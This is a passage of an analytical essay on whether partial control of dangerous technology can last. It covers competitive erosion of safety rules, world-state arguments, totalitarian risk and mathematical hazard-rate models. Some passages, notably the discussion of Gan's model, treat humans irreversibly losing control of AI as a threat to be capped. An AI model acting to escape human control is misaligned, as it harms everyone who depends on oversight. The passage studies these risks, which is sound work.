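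The same pressure applies to any safety rule that puts those who adopt it at a disadvantage. Suppose two economies start out equal, and one accepts restrictions that make it fall behind by half a percent a year. After ten years the other economy is 5% larger, which few people would notice. After a century it is 65% larger, and after five centuries about twelve times as large. The half percent is invented, but the example shows how competition could be eroding controls without leaving much trace in a record that begins in 1945.

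Assadi provides good evidence against his own worry. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Relaxing these restrictions would apparently make them more competitive, since they would have more energy without the illness and lost working hours caused by air pollution, but they have not done so. Political constitutions and world religions have also lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

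He gives two reasons why this freedom may be temporary. People now live far above subsistence, so they can make choices that put them at a disadvantage, but this surplus could disappear if growth ends and population keeps rising. Technology also currently changes too fast for any practice to spread worldwide before conditions change again.

Assadi's point about the speed of change is in tension with the four-step argument against partial control. If Assadi is right, fast technological change protects costly rules from competition, and the pressure on them grows when progress slows. Competition would then undermine the controls most during a halt to progress, which is the escape from catastrophe in the four-step argument.

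### What could stop the competition

Assadi thinks it is hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of three conditions. One is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Another is strong multilateral coordination, which could do the same without a central authority. For example, in the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, and the fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons is an example on a larger scale.

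A strong defensive advantage would remove the need to coordinate, because a community could safely ignore its competitors. For example, as farming spread over the continents, some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands may have kept their way of life because farmers could not yet reach them by sea.

Let $W$, $M$ and $D$ stand for world government, strong multilateral coordination and strong defensive advantage, let a bar mean that the condition is absent, and let $E$ be an evolutionary future. Assadi sets a lower bound on its probability by multiplying:

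$$P(E) \ge P(\bar W)\times P(\bar M \mid \bar W)\times P(\bar D \mid \bar W, \bar M).$$

With invented probabilities of 70%, 60% and 80% for the conditions, the bound is $0.7\times0.6\times0.8$, or about 34%. Assadi also allows for the chance that humanity goes extinct, or loses power to uncontrolled AI, before competition can run its course. If that chance is 20%, the bound falls to about 27%. To get the original bound below 1%, someone would have to be 99% sure that one condition fails, or give each condition about an 80% chance of failing even if the earlier ones hold. Assadi doesn't recommend a particular figure, but wants to show that dismissing an evolutionary future takes a lot of confidence about something.

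The product is a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing. Assadi states this assumption, but the restrictions on nuclear power give some reason to doubt it. If the chance in that case were one half, the same inputs would give 17% instead of 34%. On the other hand, the conditions must also last once they appear. A world government that ruled for a million years before breaking up would cover only a tiny part of the time in which the earth can support life.

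None of this shows that partial collective control must end. Strong multilateral coordination is compatible with a world of separate states, and Assadi suggests that promoting it may be more promising than promoting world government. His argument mainly counts against weak partial control. The Alanya fishery is an encouraging case but an easy one, because neighbours can see a fisher in the wrong spot, whereas a laboratory can hide forbidden work.

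### Why states might merge

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, argues that rivalry between states will eventually lead to a world state, which will end that rivalry. He guesses that this will happen within one or two centuries, although his argument does not depend on the date. He defines a world state as an organization with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. It would not need a single army or a single leader, and countries could keep control of their culture, economy and local politics. A completed European Union extended to the whole world would qualify.

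The argument begins with arms races between states, which live in what scholars of international relations call *anarchy*, meaning that no authority stands above them and each has to protect itself. When one state arms out of fear, its neighbours feel threatened and arm as well. Because a technical lead can win a war, states compete for better weapons as well as more of them, and war becomes more destructive. Wendt then draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argues that as weapons become more destructive, a state has to be larger to protect its people. Deudney compares the states of the past to billiard balls and nuclear-age states to eggs, since one quick blow can now destroy them. In 1955, von Neumann had argued much the same about Europe's shrinking military safety.

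Wendt does not think weapons are enough to bring about a world government. Nuclear powers can deter each other, so they may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Even if all states would be safer under a common power, each would have to trust the others while they were building it, before anyone could enforce the bargain.

He therefore adds a second force, the desire for recognition, which he takes from the philosopher Hegel. People and groups want others to accept them as having rights and a standing of their own. A master can force a slave to show respect, but the respect is worth little to him because he does not regard the slave as an equal, and the slave will resist when possible. Unequal recognition is therefore costly to maintain, and Wendt concludes that only equal recognition is stable in the long run. When groups do recognize each other,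 they also begin to see themselves as members of a larger group. He expects five stages:

1. In a *system of states*, states treat each other as enemies without rights. Either one conquers the rest or they wear each other out and agree to mutual recognition.
2. In a *society of states*, they accept each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. These wars become more expensive, and citizens grow less willing to die in them once their country's existence is no longer at stake.
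3. In a *world society*, states expect to settle disputes peacefully, but nothing protects them from one that breaks the rules.
4. Under *collective security*, they treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but each keeps the right to refuse its help.
5. In a *world state*, decisions about the use of force bind everyone.

Because Wendt allows for skipped stages and long reversals, he can treat any setback as temporary, which makes his theory hard to test. He also concedes that very unequal political orders have lasted a long time. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, argues that the claim of inevitability leaves too little room for human agency. Human choices could presumably keep states apart as well as bring them together. Wendt's argument supports a tendency toward a world state better than it supports a certain result.

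Even if Wendt is right, a world state might come too late. At the illustrative hazard rate of 1% a year, civilization would have only a 13% chance of lasting two centuries. Wendt's world state would control organized violence, which is a much narrower task than controlling technology. It could prevent a war between great powers and perhaps end their arms races, while firms and laboratories went on inventing whatever they liked. Institutions would have really changed, but the world could still have only partial control over technological change.

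### Why rivalry might reproduce itself

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz drew the opposite conclusion from anarchy. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, his theory holds that states can rely only on themselves and judge a policy by whether it helps them survive and grow stronger. When one state becomes too powerful, the others tend to combine against it instead of joining it. An attempt to rule the world therefore provokes opposition, and if the opposition wins, there are still several states with no authority above them.

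Waltz argues in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that new weapons and changes in the number of great powers affect how states behave within the international system but do not change the system itself. According to *The Relevance of Realism*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article, he did not expect the spread of democracy to change it much either, because without an outside authority, even a democratic state cannot be sure that "today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy".

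On this view, partial control is roughly what we should expect, because states will sign treaties that serve their interests but keep the means to protect themselves if the treaties fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a good example. As Assadi explains, it helps countries use civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are seeking weapons in violation of their treaty obligations, but it cannot use force against them.

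The nuclear age fits Waltz better than Wendt. The number of nuclear-armed states has grown from one to nine, and none has handed its arsenal to a common authority. But Wendt made his guess of one or two centuries in 2003, so most of that time remains, and the record so far is only modest evidence against him.

A balance of power could break down if one country pulled so far ahead that the rest combined could not match it. Assadi points out that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. A similar jump could take a country that already has 15% to about 95%, and he mentions self-improving AI as one possible cause. But several countries might speed up at about the same time, and even a huge economic lead might not be enough to upset the balance. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and its artillery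 within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

Waltz's argument supports the view that a system of separate states will last, but it has very little bearing on whether civilization will survive. The coalitions that stopped Napoleon and Hitler preserved that system by fighting long wars. A war on that scale between nuclear powers could end civilization, so a mechanism that keeps rivalry going might be one of the main reasons to worry about survival.

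### Whether full control would be safer

Full control would remove the unchecked actors, but it would also remove some of the limits on tyranny. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) considers a global totalitarian state the worst case for human freedom. In an earlier post on Econlib (2005), an economics website, he traces the danger to succession. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders hands power to people who still believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind. That contact shows them a better way to live and weakens their commitment.

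A world government would free its rulers from this dilemma. They would have no foreign rivals to keep up with and no foreign example to demoralize their successors, so they could let science and the economy stagnate. In a passage Assadi quotes, Caplan adds that stagnation could even make the regime more secure, because avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes are dangerous.

Technology might solve the succession problem. Assadi describes leaders who never die of old age, and AI systems that could preserve a set of values indefinitely because they do not age and people could reset them if their goals drifted. He discusses these as ways for humanity to choose its future, but a dictator could use them just as well to choose it alone.

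Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for another thousand or more. He quotes the estimate on Econlib (2008) and admits that it involves guesswork. Because this figure includes the possibility that no world government ever forms, it understates the risk of totalitarianism if one is built on purpose. If the chance of any world government in that period were 25% (an invented figure), and lasting global totalitarianism required one, then the chance of a world government leading to lasting totalitarianism would be 20%.

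*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a would-be totalitarian regime faces several unlikely steps, since it must first dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. But if people voluntarily created a world government for good reasons, anyone who later captured it would not need to take the first step.

Whether it is worth risking tyranny to avoid catastrophe depends heavily on how dangerous partial control is. A hazard rate of 0.1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a thousand years, and someone who believed that figure might accept a one-in-five risk of tyranny instead. At 0.001% a year, the chance of catastrophe is only about 1%, and accepting the same risk of tyranny would be a terrible choice.

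A single authority could fail through an honest mistake as well as through tyranny, and it could apply that mistake everywhere. Suppose each of ten countries independently has a 10% chance of badly misjudging some technology. If the harm stays within each country's borders, the chance that all ten suffer it is one in ten billion, whereas a world authority with the same judgement would have a 10% chance of imposing it on everyone. If any one country's mistake harms the whole world, the single authority is safer, because the chance that at least one of the ten countries errs is 65%, compared with 10% for the authority.

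A single world authority has an advantage where one failure spreads everywhere, as with an engineered pandemic. It is a poor way to regulate medicines or building materials, where separate countries can learn from one another's mistakes. Countries copy each other, so their mistakes are not fully independent, but the distinction still holds. It favours strong control over a few fields and is a reason against extending that control to technology in general.

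*Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that people under a bad world government could no longer "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere, and that voters would understand even less about a world government than they do about national ones. The objection about exit is fairly strong for ordinary policy but weaker for the most dangerous technologies, because moving abroad does not protect anyone from a global catastrophe.

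### Who would hold the power

People who already want more power can also use a catastrophe as an excuse to take it. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' use of emergency powers to reassert their authority. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act's provisions broadly support today's surveillance system. Nuclear weapons led to much greater secrecy and gave one person, the president, the ability to launch an attack. Richard Nixon once boasted that one telephone call from his office could kill seventy million people within twenty-five minutes.

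Cremer and Kemp also doubt that such measures work. They cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after controlling for the disaster's size and severity. That may be partly because governments turn to emergency powers when a disaster is already going badly. Cremer and Kemp find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also note that the builders of the most dangerous technologies, such as military industries, large technology firms and powerful states, often control the surveillance too. A world authority that relied on these builders for information would have trouble restraining them.

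Cremer and Kemp would rather ban or pause dangerous technologies and give citizens more say over which risks to take. They cite the 1976 convention against the hostile use of environmental modification as a successful ban. It followed American attempts to extend the monsoon during the Vietnam War and seems to have curtailed further research. This restraint was probably easy, since weather modification was never as valuable to a great power as nuclear weapons or advanced AI.

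Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the political scientist Nathan Sears's proposal to extend security policy from the nation to the species. Somebody would have to decide what humanity is and what threatens it, and Hobson and Corry fear that existing powers would do so and present their own interests as everyone's. A "global security elite" could then act within the present international hierarchy while claiming to protect the species. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and close, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency measures against a threat can end when the threat does, but a government that uses them against every possible risk may never have a reason to stop.

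These criticisms would apply to a powerful coalition as well as to a world state, and they make it harder to assume that "collective" control would really be collective. They do not show that partial control is safe, and Hobson and Corry do not claim to have an alternative ready.

Luke Kemp extends the worry about concentrated power to all of history in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls societies built on domination "Goliaths" and argues that inequality makes them fragile. Elites take a growing share of wealth, compete with one another for status and let public institutions decay, until a drought, an epidemic or an invasion brings the weakened society down. Many ordinary people were better off after past collapses, but he thinks a global collapse would be far worse because of nuclear weapons and because so few people could now feed themselves.

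By this reasoning, a world state could be the largest Goliath, with no outsiders to help rebuild after it fell. But the historical evidence is only indirect, because past states had neighbours who could invade them or take in people who fled, and a world state would have none. It might therefore last longer than any earlier empire, as Caplan fears, rather than collapse, as Kemp fears. Kemp's argument also counts against the present world, where much wealth and power is already concentrated.

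Bostrom concedes many of these dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, allow an intolerant majority to impose its views and make everyone else guarded and conventional. A world government would create a single point of failure. One captured by a pernicious ideology or special interest might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way. It could also become sluggish or drift away from the public interest. He weighs these dangers against possible gains, including fewer wars, lower military spending and less crime.

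Bostrom says the case for global governance and surveillance is roughly as strong as the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he does not say where the overall balance lies. Cremer and Kemp are therefore wrong to call extreme surveillance his preferred solution, though they have good reason to worry about how an ambitious government might read him. His position leaves the main question open, because nobody knows that probability or how often a world authority would turn out badly.

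### Routes between anarchy and a world state

In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney responds to the vulnerability of states by proposing an order in which governments restrain one another so that none can fight freely or dominate the others. He uses the United States between 1787 and the Civil War as a model. The states joined a union strong enough to keep peace among them, but divided its powers and kept much of their own authority. For nuclear weapons, this means arms control that stops any one government or leader from starting a war quickly.

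The American example lasted for 74 years before it broke down, and the war that followed left a stronger central government. This outcome is uncomfortably close to Wendt's view that looser structures are only transitional. Wendt thinks any arrangement short of a world state will remain unstable as long as a rogue great power can use violence without answering to anyone. Mutual restraint depends on great powers staying bound even when they would benefit from breaking free.

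It must also assume that states can make promises and check that they are kept. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that one of them would win a war 60% of the time. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid the damage of a war, but the stronger country might use its gains to demand more later. He discusses treaties in which governments deposit large sums that they lose if they cheat, and machines that rivals build together to enforce an agreement.

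Joint machines can be hard to trust. In 2015, entrants in the Underhanded C Contest, a competition for programs that look harmless but contain a hidden trick, had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads. Assadi reports that the winner wrote a program that could accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The contest shows that inspecting the code may not be enough, but not that verification is impossible, since entrants were supposed to cheat.

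Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes a proposal that relies less on promises. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he calls for faster progress on technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. He names this programme *d/acc*, where the "d" can stand for defensive or decentralized. If it worked well enough, it would create something like Assadi's strong defensive advantage, and people would not need a world authority to watch everyone.

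The programme depends on defence beating attack for the dangers that matter most, arriving in time and reaching enough people. It would not protect against one of Nielsen's dominant recipes for ruin, which hardly any defence would work against. Buterin himself acknowledged in January 2025 that defences might come too late, and suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power sharply for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. That fallback would need much of the central coordination that the programme is meant to avoid.

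Defensive technology can also make it safer for its owner to attack. Assadi observes that if a single nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might be able to use its own missiles to conquer the world. A vaccine is much less worrying, because protecting one population does little to help it attack another. Cremer and Kemp object more generally to speeding up some technologies and slowing down others. They doubt that anyone can tell years or decades in advance which inventions will be dangerous, and they see no reason to think that such fine adjustment is easier than a ban. But a ban requires some of the same foresight, and vaccines and clean air are useful even if the forecasts are wrong.

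Nielsen proposes increasing the supply of safety so that it keeps up with the power of technology. Governments and other institutions would have to supply the kinds of safety that markets neglect. This is less ambitious than a world state, but broader than Buterin's programme because it includes rules and institutions as well as inventions.

It assumes that somebody will pay for protection that benefits everyone, and that people can recognize which protection they need before a disaster. Societies have spent heavily on fire safety for generations, but much of that spending came after fires had destroyed buildings and killed people. If a danger could end civilization the first time it occurred, institutions would have to learn from small accidents, near misses and calculations, and persuade governments to pay on that evidence alone.

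## Mathematical models of risk over time

A civilization can last without ever eliminating risk, provided the risk falls fast enough. Let $h_1$ be the hazard rate in the first century, $h_2$ the rate in the second, and so on. The chance of surviving $n$ centuries is then

$$S_n=(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n).$$

If every rate is below one, this chance approaches a positive limit when the sum $h_1+h_2+h_3+\cdots$ is finite and approaches zero when it is infinite.

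One half of the proof uses the inequality $1-h \le e^{-h}$. The chance of surviving $n$ centuries is therefore at most $e^{-(h_1+\cdots+h_n)}$, which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. The other half covers the case where the sum is finite. From some century onward, the remaining rates then add up to less than one half, and the chance of a catastrophe at any time from then on cannot exceed their sum. A civilization has some chance of reaching that century, and if it does, it has a better than even chance of lasting forever.

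If the hazard rate stays at 20% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, and the chance of surviving a hundred is about one in five billion. If the rate starts at 20% and halves every century, the rates add up to 40%. The chance of survival is then 72% after two centuries and 66% after five, and it never falls below about 65%. People living in the first century face the same 20% risk in both cases, so they could learn almost nothing from their own experience about which future they had.

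A falling risk per century is not always enough to give a civilization a chance of lasting forever. Suppose the risk is 20% in the first century, half of 20% in the second, a third of 20% in the third, and so on. The risk falls toward zero, but the sum of the risks over all centuries is infinite, so the chance of survival also falls toward zero. It is 54% after ten centuries and 22% after a thousand. Most people, though, do not ask that a civilization last forever. At a constant risk of one in a million per year, it would have even odds of lasting almost 700,000 years.

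### What the future is worth at constant risk

The philosopher David Thorstad uses a constant-risk model to question how much good people can do by preventing a catastrophe. The model, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, gives every century of human existence the same value $v$ and the same risk $r$. Catastrophe means extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. The expected value of the future is

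$$V=v(1-r)+v(1-r)^2+v(1-r)^3+\cdots=v\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by $fr$. A civilization that gets through enjoys this century and the expected value of the rest, which together come to $v+v(1-r)/r$, or $v/r$. The cut is therefore worth

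$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv.$$

If the risk is the same every century, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and eliminating it is worth no more than one century. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the permanent risk is high, because preventing one catastrophe then mostly gives humanity time until the next. Taking a tenth of a percentage point off a risk of 20% is worth a hundredth as much as taking it off a risk of 0.2%.

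Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value because the future could be very long. He does not deny that reducing it may be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today. In his model, a 10% cut in risk is still worth ten years of human existence. The result also holds fairly well if later centuries are more valuable than this one. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, he lets value grow in proportion to the number of centuries, and a 10% cut is then worth half a century at a risk of 20% and fifty centuries at 0.2%.

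For institutions, the more interesting case is a lasting reduction in risk. Reducing a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century adds only five-ninths of a century to expected survival, but reducing it by nine-tenths adds 45 centuries. A modest permanent improvement in partial control would therefore do little for long-run survival if the world is as dangerous as the pessimists think. Only a very large improvement, or one that kept growing, would make a substantial difference.

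### Whether the dangerous period will end

The future is much more valuable if the present is a time of perils, which Thorstad models as a number of centuries with a 20% risk each, followed by a much lower risk forever. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming that the later risk is 0.1% per century.

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of getting through it | Value of the cut, in centuries |
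|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 16 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 8.3 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 1% | 0.4 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first person should do almost anything to survive the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do.

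So the dangerous period has to be short and the safety afterwards very good, and Thorstad argues that believers in a time of perils have to give reasons to expect both. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology has great destructive power. Future technology will probably have more, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising unless people learn to manage it. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for optimism too vague or too weak. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularized the idea of a time of perils, hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but hardly explained how. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but would do little against a hostile superintelligence or a pathogen that its makers could also send to Mars.

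Thorstad argues that uniting humanity could make safety at most twenty times as important to those in charge, which is less than the pessimist needs. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would multiply the number of people such a country cares about by at most twenty. His estimate understates the effect of unity because it leaves out that unity would also remove much of the rivalry that leads countries to build dangerous weapons.

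The researcher Carl Shulman is more hopeful. In a 2022 comment that the EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes, he thinks it quite likely that the yearly risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives, for seven reasons:

1. Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.
2. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization will protect them from biological threats.
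3. Advanced technology will let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter.
4. Local production will make it easier to rebuild after a disruption.
5. Space colonies will survive local disasters.
6. AI that shares human goals will block AI that does not.
7. Technology will make policies stable, so that AI police could enforce a ban on war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Natural disasters matter least. Ord, whose figures Thorstad uses, puts natural existential risk over the next century at one in ten thousand and total existential risk at one in six. Cheap protection against disease would matter far more, and countries could install it without waiting for a world authority. Local production and shelter from nuclear winter would mainly help survivors rebuild, which might be enough to make an otherwise existential catastrophe temporary.

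AI has the largest role on Shulman's list, but Thorstad explicitly leaves it out of his critique because it raises too many separate questions. His paper therefore answers appeals to wisdom and space travel well, but not Shulman's most important reasons. Those reasons have a different weakness, because police systems that could enforce a weapons ban for billions of years would amount to something close to full control, at least over weapons. Shulman's case for the survival of civilization thus partly relies on partial control ending. His reasons are also predictions about technology that nobody has built yet, and at Thorstad's 20% risk per century, humanity would have only about an even chance of lasting three centuries to build it.

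### Why faster growth might be safer

If safety lies on the far side of a dangerous period, it may make sense to hurry. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, develop this thought into the best formal challenge to the claim that speed destabilizes. They begin with a world that has no safety policy, where the hazard rate $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology $A$. Adding up the hazard over all time gives the cumulative risk $X$, and the chance of surviving for ever is $e^{-X}$. They then add it up by level of technology instead of by date:

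$$X=\int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA,$$

where $\dot A$ is the speed at which technology advances. Speed is in the denominator because a world that advances faster spends less time at each level. If a dangerous stretch of technology carries a hazard of 0.2% a year and takes fifty years to cross, it adds 0.1 to the cumulative risk. At double speed it adds 0.05.

If better technology never lowers the hazard enough, $X$ is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Otherwise $X$ is finite and faster progress reduces it. Either way, faster progress cannot lower the chance of surviving for ever, while a permanent halt makes catastrophe certain because it freezes the hazard at a positive level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs again, and if this were repeated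 enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

This reasoning does not account for when the catastrophe happens. Even if people are certain to die out eventually, they may still care whether it takes fifty years or fifty thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilization's life expectancy in such a case.

The reasoning also assumes that danger comes from having a technology. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, distinguishes this *state risk*, which builds up over time, from *step risk*, which comes from a single event such as switching on the first superintelligent AI. In an online discussion of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader objected that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard might drop almost to zero because nobody would be inventing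 new dangers.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard proportional to $\dot A^{\zeta}$, where $\dot A$ is the speed of progress. If $\zeta$ is 1, each new invention carries the same risk however quickly it follows the last, so speed doesn't affect the total. If $\zeta$ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years, so the total doubles. Halting is then safest if there is no state risk. Nobody knows the true value of $\zeta$, and it surely differs between technologies. Rushed work on a single reactor or AI model is probably more dangerous than the same work done slowly.

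The newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) is more qualified in its support for fast growth. It concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, adds that there may be a finite safest growth rate, but that it remains above zero as long as there is any state risk. This is a good argument against stopping all technological development forever, but it does not show whether the present growth rate is above or below the safest one.

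### Why richer societies may buy more safety

Nothing so far explains why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer is that people become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer. In their second model, $A$ is the most that the world could consume with its technology, $x$ is the share that it does consume, and the rest goes to safety. That includes both direct spending and the income people give up by banning risky methods. Consumption and the hazard rate are

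$$C=Ax,\qquad \delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}.$$

The constant $\bar\delta$ sets the general level of danger, $\alpha$ measures how much technology adds to it, and $\beta$ measures how strongly restraint reduces it. Because $\beta$ is assumed to be greater than $\alpha$, the hazard would fall if a society kept its consumption steady and put all its new wealth into safety.

An ideal planner keeps buying safety until a little more would cost as much as it is worth. Once the planner has begun to buy any, this means

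$$C^{1-\gamma}=\beta\,\delta\,V,$$

where $V$ is the value of civilization's future and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If $\gamma$ is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer. The value of the future levels off, so the hazard has to shrink too. With their central estimate of 1.5, the hazard that the planner tolerates eventually halves each time consumption quadruples. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, the hazard does not fall fast enough and catastrophe is certain.

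The result is an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, named after the economists' theory that pollution rises as a poor country grows and falls once it is rich. In the simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines. The chance of surviving for ever from today is about 65%, which matches the example of a risk that halves every century only by coincidence. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, so the gain from speed is rather small even in a model that favours it.

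Some evidence suggests that people spend more on safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to the growing share of income spent on health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. But health care mostly benefits the person who pays for it, so it is weak evidence that people will pay to protect everyone. The simulation's long-run rates also imply that a century after the hazard begins to fall, people would consume at most about 30% of what they could, sacrificing the rest for safety. By comparison, Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure leaves out a great deal, such as the cost of regulation, but actual spending is still far below the level in the simulation.

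### Who would impose the spending

The planner in the model can decide how much the whole world spends on safety, but nobody can do so under partial control. Thorstad objects that safety is a global public good, so each country would prefer that others pay for it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes an earlier model in which people buy enough safety to reduce the risk, but adds that a lack of coordination could prevent this. The paper's own numerical scenarios assume instead that the hazard rises with consumption.

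A small change to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model shows how much a lack of coordination between countries could matter. Suppose twenty equal countries each produce a twentieth of the hazard and count only the harm to their own people. Each country then bears the full cost of its restraint but receives only a twentieth of the benefit. With the parameters of their simulation, and if people value the future as much as in the original model, the hazard begins to fall about a century later and peaks about seven times higher. It still falls eventually, because even selfish countries become rich enough to want safety.

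A permanent holdout would be worse. If nineteen countries eliminated their share of the hazard and the last one never restrained itself, its share would keep growing with its technology, and the chance of survival would fall to zero. Even a rich country might hold out for ever. A participant in the forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology at any level of wealth. The other countries might still be able to defend themselves against the holdout's dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which reduces the risk from many experiments at once. Partial control could therefore last if such defences work without the holdout's cooperation, but probably not otherwise.

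Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example that expresses the worry about response lags mathematically, in which faster technological growth makes catastrophe certain. Safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances, so the hazard rate is $A/(1+t)^2$, where $A$ is the level of technology. If technology grows like $(1+t)^{1/2}$, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows like $(1+t)^{3/2}$, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

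The disagreement about speed is therefore largely about what makes the world safer. Faster growth brings safety sooner if safety comes from wealth and protective technology, but outpaces it if safety depends on treaties, trust and institutional learning, which take about as long as they always have. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but say the failure would have to be severe and lasting. Free-riding among countries has lasted so far, but whether it is severe enough is an open question. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also stress that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the world safer in their model.

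### Slowing down in order to learn

A new technology may need to be adopted slowly even if it should be invented quickly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry decides when to adopt a powerful new technology while society gradually learns how dangerous it is. In the model, adoption should usually be slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement in the technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a mistake would do more damage and it is therefore worth learning more before taking the risk.

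Unregulated firms adopt too quickly because they do not bear all the damage. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that a single rule for every industry helps but generally does not solve the problem. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the paper tentatively favours a tax on machine learning together with limits on its use in particular industries. This conclusion depends on people being able to learn while they wait. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that faster adoption generally looks better in a model where people learn by using the technology.

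The two results are compatible, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner may also ban the use of risky inventions. Gan notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner study only the overall speed of technology, whereas a regulator might slow dangerous research while safety research continues. McAleese guesses that each year of delay would reduce the risk from superintelligent AI by about one percentage point, while natural disasters would add only 0.0001 points. By these estimates, delay is worthwhile unless other human-made risks exceed about 1% a year.

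*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, without delaying a leading developer so long that a rival catches up. At full speed, the developer would need 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Without better protection, the final system would carry about 57 times the monthly risk the cap allows, so safety research has to halve that risk nearly six times. If all the developer's computers worked on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The regulator allows 30 months, including a year of delay. The regulator can meet both goals only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

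In Gan's preferred plan, the developer spends the delay on safety research and then follows the original schedule. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers receive 13% less service over five years. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The plan also needs a regulator that can tell the developer how to use its computers, and Gan models the rival only as a deadline. So delay can greatly reduce the risk in principle, but only where someone can impose it and the developer uses the time well.

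### What forecasters can add

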